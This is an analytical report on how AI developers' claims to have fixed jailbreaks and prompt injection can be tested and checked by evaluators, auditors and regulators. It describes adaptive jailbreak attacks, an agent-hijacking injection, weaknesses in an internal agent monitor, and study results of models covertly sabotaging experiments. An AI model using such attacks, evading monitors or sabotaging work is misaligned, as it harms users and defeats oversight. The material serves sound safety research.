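1Password's 26.0% is the least reliable number in the table. It depends partly on how many prompts contained wrong information. The success rate was 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. Testing wrong guidance was reasonable, since a busy programmer may well give an AI agent a mistaken diagnosis. Even the 31% comes from only six flaws, chosen because they were hard. Both companies have since released stronger models.

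The grading was also unreliable. The two models graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an angry blog post that quotes useful details from the paper. For Copy Fail, 248 of 783 patches repeated a small error that the Linux maintainers had made in their first official fix and soon corrected. The graders caught the error in 24 of those patches, so the models' repairs of that flaw, at least, were worse than the published results suggest. The post also criticizes 1Password for not measuring how often human programmers succeed on such flaws. That criticism is fair, since the Linux maintainers also got the fix wrong the first time.

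Both sides had an interest in the outcome. 1Password was launching a research team. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme that uses AI to help repair open-source software (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the 1Password paper criticised two of the programme's patches. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that all of the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where she had also once worked. She found arithmetic errors in the paper and thought it ignored earlier research.

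1Password updated the paper in October. Its original title was about frontier models' patches in general, but by December, according to Yamashita (2026) in ITmedia NEWS, the title referred to patches "for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities". The new title describes what 1Password had tested much more accurately, but news reports had been repeating the broader version since August.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

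A CVE number such as CVE-2025-53770 lets people know they are discussing the same flaw. Most jailbreaks have no such number. When 0DIN reported that 11 jailbreaks it already knew of worked on Fable 5, outsiders could not tell whether one of them was the technique Amazon had found. Flaws in the ordinary software around a model are easier to catalogue. One of 1Password's six flaws, in Google's Gemini CLI coding tool, involved prompt injection and has a public identifier in GitHub's list of advisories. Hosted software used to have the same gap as jailbreaks. Until 2024, Microsoft did not issue CVE numbers for serious cloud flaws that required no action from customers. AI developers could similarly number jailbreaks and other faults, and issue a new number whenever a fix turned out to be incomplete.

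Outsiders can also read many software patches. Anyone could see what Apache had changed in Log4j 2.15.0, and several people found the remaining vulnerabilities within days. A change to a model's weights consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and a developer that adds a safety classifier rarely publishes it. Outsiders therefore have to test an AI fix by attacking the repaired product.

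Attackers read patches as well. In one test, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of the flaws they repaired. Such exploits work against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the first exploit no longer worked, and the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds were part of continuing contests, not 117 separate trials, so the result is weak evidence of how long a typical patch survives. Still, the risk that attackers will learn from a fix gives an AI developer a legitimate reason to keep the details of a classifier private. The public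 then has to rely on the developer, or on testers it has chosen, for evidence that the classifier works.

A software customer can check that a server runs Log4j 2.17.1 and know exactly which code that is. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can identify the model just as exactly. Businesses that use a hosted model can often choose a dated version, but the developer may still change the filters and system prompt around it without changing the version's name. A test result from March may therefore no longer apply to the product in May.

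Programmers use regression tests, which rerun old exploits on every new version, to catch flaws that return. Stone thought better patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in early 2022. An AI developer can likewise rerun old attacks on each new model, such as the public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One run is often enough for an ordinary program, but a model's answers vary, so its developer has to run each attack many times and include rewordings.

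Developers of hosted models have two advantages over traditional vendors. They can fix a model for every user at once, whereas the owners of SharePoint servers had to install each patch themselves. They can also monitor their own logs for further attacks, if their privacy rules allow it. xAI had both advantages with Grok, so it is harder to excuse its failure to say how many harmful images its app and website had produced.

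Stone's advice to vendors mostly applies to AI developers. She recommends looking for the cause before writing the fix, searching for variants of the reported flaw, and showing the planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who is often the first to see a way around the fix. That last step might have improved OpenAI's first fix for the ShadowLeak attack. Finding the cause is the hardest step to apply to AI, because a model has no equivalent of the line of code that packed mruby's inputs wrongly. The best fix an AI developer can offer may be one that blocks the known attacks and many of their variants.

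Li and Paxson's 7% failure rate comes from programmers who could read the faulty code, change it directly, and rerun the same test and get the same result. AI developers usually have none of these advantages, so their fixes probably fail at least as often, though the 7% can't serve as an estimate of their failure rate.

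## How much testing does a claim of success need?

A developer that reruns an old attack on a repaired model has to decide how many runs are enough. Suppose an attack worked one time in five before the repair and fails in all 20 runs afterward. This result isn't conclusive, because an attack that still worked 10% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about one time in eight.

### Clean results from small tests

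A failure is a run in which the attack gets past the safeguard. If each run has probability p of failure, and no run affects another, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, more than 95% of tests of that size would produce at least one failure. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is very close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three.

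| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The upper bound on a failure rate depends on whether runs from different models are pooled. When Lynch and colleagues ran their research-sabotage scenario 20 times on each model, ten of the models never sabotaged the experiment covertly. Pooling those 200 runs gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the ten models' average rate of covert sabotage. But any one of those models had only 20 runs, so it might still covertly sabotage the experiment up to 14% of the time. The single-model bound is the relevant one for a company that wants a research assistant, because it will install only one model.

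Comparing results before and after a repair takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose there were 4 failures in 20 runs before the repair and none in 20 runs after it. If the repair did nothing, the four failures were equally likely to occur anywhere in the 40 runs, and the chance that all four fell in the first 20 is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37, or 5.3%. Fisher's exact test, the standard method for small counts, normally includes the equally lopsided result in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. A useless repair would therefore produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in nine. With twice as many runs and the same failure rates (8 in 40, then none in 40), that would happen only about one time in 190, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

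When a test does produce failures, an interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Lynch and colleagues print 95% intervals with their charts, calculated with the Wilson formula. By that formula, the 2 runs in 20 in which Claude Opus 4.7 interfered with the experiment fit a true rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. For Opus 4.8, which interfered in 5 of 20, the range is 11% to 47%. The ranges overlap too much to tell from these runs which model interferes more often.

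### Attackers who try again

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is about 10% over ten attempts, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks may therefore work well against a person who tries a few times but poorly against a program that tries hundreds of times.

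Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. Some developers now publish rates measured at several numbers of attempts, so the formula can be checked. The table compares measured rates with what the formula predicts from the first-attempt rate. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 were reported by The Decoder, those for Opus 4.6 by VentureBeat, and the rest by Anthropic.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Formula's prediction |
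|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Opus 5 therefore seems much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, at least to these attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on all its prompt injection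 tests. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its tests of agents, so a customer can't assume that progress on one fault extends to another.

The measured rates fall below the formula's predictions mainly because successes cluster. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacker had 200 attempts at Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios on a graphical interface. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

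Clustering also reduces the amount of evidence in a test. The 2,800 attempts cover only 14 scenarios, so most of them reveal little about how Opus 5 will do in a new one. Finding one weak scenario in 14 is compatible with nearly 30% of all scenarios being weak. For the same reason, 300 different rewordings of an attack are much better evidence than 10 rewordings run 30 times each.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a result of zero successful attacks with safeguards, which also needs an upper bound. The bound is 2.3% if each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one test. It would be 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, but they almost certainly weren't. Opus 4.8 failed in one scenario with the same safeguards, and the difference could easily be chance. The results without safeguards are much better evidence of progress, because the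 number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 81 to 11.

The formula leaves out two other features of real attacks. Jain and colleagues found that attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances of success. A developer may also notice a string of blocked requests and close the account, which lowers the attacker's chances. Neither effect is easy to calculate, so measured rates at one, ten and 100 attempts are far more informative than a single rate and a formula.

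### Rare failures at a large scale

A chatbot that gives one dangerous answer per million conversations would pass almost any test, but with a hundred million conversations a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. By the rule of three, a developer would have to run and grade 3 million test conversations, and find no dangerous answers, to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate down to one in a million.

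*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small test can miss. The researchers gave five small downloadable models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The rate rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five.

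An automated judge graded the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 tries. Even so, a single answer per request is a poor guide to what millions of users will see.

Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate rare failures with fewer samples, based on a statistical technique called importance sampling. They use activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers. They then count each harmful answer as a fraction: 1 divided by how many times more likely the unsafe version was to give that answer than the real model. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and was 5,000 times more likely than the real model to give each one. The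 estimated rate for the real model is 250/500 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

In their tests, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal signals and probabilities, which a developer has but a chat user does not. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be very wrong for another.

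In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures of a large deployment from a small test. They measured the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, which is possible even if the model nearly always refuses. A few queries are far riskier than the rest, and the riskiest query in a large batch tends to be worse than the riskiest in a small one. They found that each time the batch grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in magnitude by about the same proportion.

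For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works one time in 1,000 (10^−3), and the riskiest of 1,000 queries works one time in 100 (10^−2). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000. The riskiest of the 100,000 queries would then work about 13% of the time, although no query in the small test worked more than 1% of the time. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extends it.

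Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. Their forecasts of the risk for 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, their forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

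An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for deciding whether to delay a launch, but too rough to publish as a failure rate. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, as a stand-in for useful instructions. The method also assumes that users' queries will resemble the test queries and that attackers won't adapt.

### Two public phrases

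Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for the Amazon technique is hard to interpret without the number of cases tested. If the classifier missed one of 200 cases, it blocked 99.5% of them, but the 95% upper bound on its true miss rate is more than 2%. If it missed 50 of 10,000, it blocked the same percentage, but the upper bound is only about 0.6%. To be 95% confident that the true block rate was over 99%, Anthropic would have needed about 300 cases with no misses, or more cases if the classifier missed any.

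The consequences also depend on how the misses arise. If they are random, an attacker who sends the same request 100 times against a 1% miss rate has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If a few wordings always get through, most attackers will keep failing, but anyone who finds one of those wordings will succeed every time. Neither case matters much if the answers that got through really were too vague to help an attacker, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how useful those answers were.

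Before the launch, Anthropic reported that testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, hours of searching can replace runs in the calculation, and the upper bound is about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Ten full-time testers work 400 hours a week, so the result doesn't rule out that they would find a universal jailbreak in their first week.

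The assumption of a constant rate becomes even less realistic once a product is public. If 100,000 people each spend an hour trying to break it, they do 100 times as much searching as the bounty did. On average, they would find one universal jailbreak even if the rate were 300 times lower than the bound. They also share what they find, so they can build on each other's partial techniques, and finished ones reach people who couldn't have found them alone. Skill matters too, since an expert at the UK's AI Security Institute would probably find more in an hour than a beginner would. The rate could also fall over time, as people run out of easy ideas or the developer blocks the techniques they report.

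Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) states in its summary that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". It gives no number of testing hours alongside this statement, so a reader of the summary can't work out even this rough bound.

### Errors that more runs cannot correct

All these calculations treat the test as a random sample of what will happen later, but attackers choose whatever works. The Turin laboratory's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites.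 A developer could therefore use 50,000 attempts to measure the success rate of fixed disguises very precisely and still learn almost nothing about the attacks that produce most of the successes.

Even an adaptive test can be out of date. In its coding tests of Opus 5, Anthropic used an attacker that had practised on earlier models. Jain and colleagues found that saved attacks worked far less often on models they hadn't originally beaten, which suggests that Anthropic's approach makes the new model look safer than it is. On the other hand, the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage that few real attackers have.

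Graders also make mistakes. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort their transcripts, and they note that their intervals do not cover this judge's errors. If a grader catches 80% of failures, 300 runs with nothing flagged put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. False alarms can distort the results more when real failures are rare. If a model gives 10 harmful answers in 10,000 and the grader also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the developer will see about 110 apparent failures, of which about 100 are mistakes. The Turin researchers had every answer flagged as harmful judged a second time, which removes many false alarms but can't recover harmful answers that the grader passed the first time.

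A test can also miss the setting where the harm occurs. By the rule of three, the 200 clean attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment mean a failure rate below 1.5%. That figure is valid for the coding environment but does not apply to the graphical interface, where the same model did far worse. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem, and more runs of the same test would not show how large its effect is.

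### Evidence for a fix, from narrow claims to broad ones

A developer that claims to have fixed its model's response to one reported prompt doesn't need to monitor millions of conversations. But the broader its claim, the more of the following evidence it needs.

1. The original failure no longer reproduces. This supports a claim to have fixed the reported instance, provided the developer measured how often the attack worked before the repair and ran it enough times afterwards. If it used to work in one run out of five, 20 clean runs are too few and 300 are plenty.

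2. Variants that the developer did not use while building the repair also fail. This supports a claim about the class of requests that the variants represent. People who didn't work on the repair should write them, and each variant should count once however many times the developer runs it.

3. Attackers who adapt to the repaired model fail. This supports a claim that the fix resists people who are trying to get round it, up to the level of skill and effort in the test. The developer should report success rates at several numbers of attempts, along with the number of scenarios in which anything worked.

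4. The fix works on every product surface, meaning every app, website and interface through which people can reach the model. Without this evidence, a claim about the product is really a claim about one way of using it. A test of Grok's public account could not have supported a claim about its website.

5. The developer reports false positives. This supports a claim that the repair tells harmful requests from harmless ones, since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass the first four tests. The share of sessions that trigger a safeguard, which Anthropic reported when it launched Fable 5, is not enough, because it combines justified blocks with mistaken ones.

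6. Outsiders get similar results with their own attacks and graders. This supports a claim that the result does not depend on the developer's choices. If they only rerun the developer's test, they may repeat its mistakes.

7. Monitoring after release agrees with the tests. This is the only direct evidence for a claim about harm to the public. In June, Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content, as SecurityWeek reported. The value of such a review depends on how many conversations it covered and what share of bad ones it would have caught. A developer can measure that share by planting known bad conversations among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find.

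## Who can check a claim, and what follows if it is false?

To check a repair, an outsider needs access to the repaired model, some idea of what the developer changed, and the freedom to publish unfavorable results. Reporters can publish what they like, but they see only the public product. Government institutes and the independent evaluator METR see much more, but they have to negotiate the terms with the developer.

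| Checker | Access | Who pays | What it can publish | Does it test repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Models and safeguards, by voluntary agreement | US government | What officials allow | Sometimes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards, by voluntary agreement | UK government | Its own reports, usually without details that would help attackers | Sometimes |
| METR | Internal data, staff and documents, by agreement | Mostly donors; developers supply free use of models | Its conclusions, though the developer may redact the evidence | Rarely |
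| Bug bounty hunters | The public product or a special test version | The developer | Often nothing without permission | If the developer invites them back |
| Reporters | The public product | Their employer | Almost anything | When the repair is news |

### Government institutes

Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can force a developer to hand over a model, but both have tested safeguards while developers were still working on them. OpenAI described some of this work in a September 2025 post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, with access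 to prototypes and to versions of the model without the usual refusals, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports.

This is close to a good check of a repair, because the testers knew how the safeguards worked and could respond to changes. But the public account of it comes from OpenAI. CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards also reached the public through the developer, Anthropic.

The UK institute has published more, including its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, in which it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding one took more than seven hours of expert work on one model, compared with about ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. This measurement would be very useful for checking claimed fixes if the institute made it on the same product before and after a repair.

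### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR doesn't need to run attacks to catch a claim that goes further than its evidence, because these reviews mostly examine the developer's reasoning.

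In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. That spring, METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, so its agreement does not mean that it found the report's evidence sufficient.

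The August report led to a more serious disagreement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the boost that AI gave to Anthropic's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

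Anthropic's sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But it left out the uncertainty, and most readers would have imagined a figure well below two. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

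Anthropic soon changed its own position. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) noted that the company had told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The timing doesn't prove that METR's review caused the change.

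### What METR could not publish

METR could compare the two versions because it had unusual access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

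Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern, and METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say where the redactions mattered. Even so, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

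Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses that METR disclosed. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator with no legal right of access always has this problem, however honest its staff are.

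Review terms vary. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of the misalignment section in its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they kept all their conclusions. However, they had only the internal risk report, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but not whether it had described its tests accurately.

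METR has rarely checked a repair. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks at OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version that OpenAI was running up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. The two groups were best placed to test the patches and had already shown that they could find vulnerabilities, so a short return visit would have been a good use of their time.

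An evaluator may also check the wrong version of a model. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, argues that developers often run models internally with important safeguards switched off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes him as saying that published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of how the companies had used the models. He based this on the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are too few to show how common the practice is. They do show that a safeguard that works well on the public product can be missing when a model escapes from a test.

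### Bug bounties and the press

Bug bounties attract people with unusual skills, and the developer pays only for results. But the developer also decides what counts as a fault and who can talk about it. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak secret, at least until the developer has fixed the fault. But if the secrecy continues afterwards, a participant who finds that the fix doesn't work can't tell the public.

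Reporters can test public products without a developer's consent and repeat the tests whenever they like. Reuters tested Grok in the days after X announced its fix and again two weeks later, and no regulator did as much that month. GAO investigators don't need consent either, but they have not published a repeat of their tests. Reporters usually make a few dozen attempts at most and can't see a company's logs, so although they are good at showing that a broad claim is false, they can't confirm that a repair works.

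### When employees talk to evaluators

Evaluators can't ask for documents they don't know exist, so they depend heavily on what employees feel able to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives OpenAI's reason as a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

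The three researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because neither side has published the messages. OpenAI may have had good grounds, because a company that gives an evaluator access still has secrets that employees shouldn't pass on. But whatever OpenAI intended, a researcher who knows that a fix has failed now has more reason to ask a lawyer before telling METR. Companies could reduce this problem by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator.

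### The auditors due by 31 December

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines. According to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to announce how it will introduce controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

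A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They could still become important in checking claims of a fix if they can test repairs and publish the results, but they will depend on fees from the companies they audit. Accountants who audit public companies have the same conflict of interest, but they need a licence, follow common standards and answer to a regulator that inspects their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements.

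### The US rule against deceptive claims

None of these checkers can punish a developer for a false claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a developer that makes one, because section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC defined a deceptive claim as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances" about something that matters to the consumer's choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to deceive.

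A 1984 FTC statement also requires advertisers to have "a reasonable basis" for their claims "before they are disseminated". How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts would expect. An advertiser that mentions a particular level of proof must have at least that much. Under this rule, an AI developer that announced a 99% block rate before running the tests would have broken the law even if the tests later confirmed the figure.

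In its case against Zoom, the video-calling company, the FTC judged a technical security claim by how customers would understand it. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which normally means that only the people in a conversation can read it. According to the FTC's 2020 complaint, Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. Zoom had admitted that spring that it used the term differently from most people, but having its own definition didn't help. It settled without paying a fine, but had to set up a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought this too weak.

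Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and many American schools bought them. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. One scanner had let through a seven-inch knife, which a student used to stab another student. According to the FTC's complaint, the school then made the scanner more sensitive, and about half its alarms were false. An AI developer that blocks more attacks by refusing more harmless requests may have the same problem if it has advertised that its product does well at both blocking attacks and answering harmless requests.

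The case closest to an overstated fix claim involves Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the tool's developers had trained it mainly on academic writing, and that in an independent test on general text it was right only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The settlement requires Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested a safeguard on a coding agent and then advertised the result for a browser.

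The companies had mostly stopped making the claims before these three settlements, none of which included a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of a settlement order.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency had also demanded testimony from executives. Unlike METR, the FTC can compel a developer to hand over the internal test results behind a fix claim. A subpoena is not an accusation, though,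 and the agency may find nothing wrong.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids the developer of a frontier model (roughly, one trained with an extremely large amount of computing power) from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The law also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

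The law exempts a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believes a repair works but has barely tested it may still break the law. The exception protects a developer that tested carefully and was wrong. It should, because developers would have little reason to publish anything if they risked a penalty every time someone found a new jailbreak.

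The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the fix claims that ordinary users care about. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. X's announcement about Grok's undressing of women would almost certainly fall outside the provision, and Altman's statement about ChatGPT and mental health probably would too. For cyberattacks, the definition covers what a model does without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a false claim to have fixed a jailbreak that only helps a human hacker.

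Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size can easily afford it, although a public finding that it had lied about catastrophic risk would damage it much more. In February 2026 Fortune reported an early dispute under the law, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case and that its wording was ambiguous. The accusation is not a legal finding, but the dispute shows that a developer can defend itself by citing ambiguity in its own framework.

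SB 53 also protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so telling them about the same danger may be riskier for an employee than telling the state.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

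### European duties

Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of the most capable models must test them, including through "adversarial testing", to find and reduce large-scale risks, and must keep records of the tests. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that gives it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

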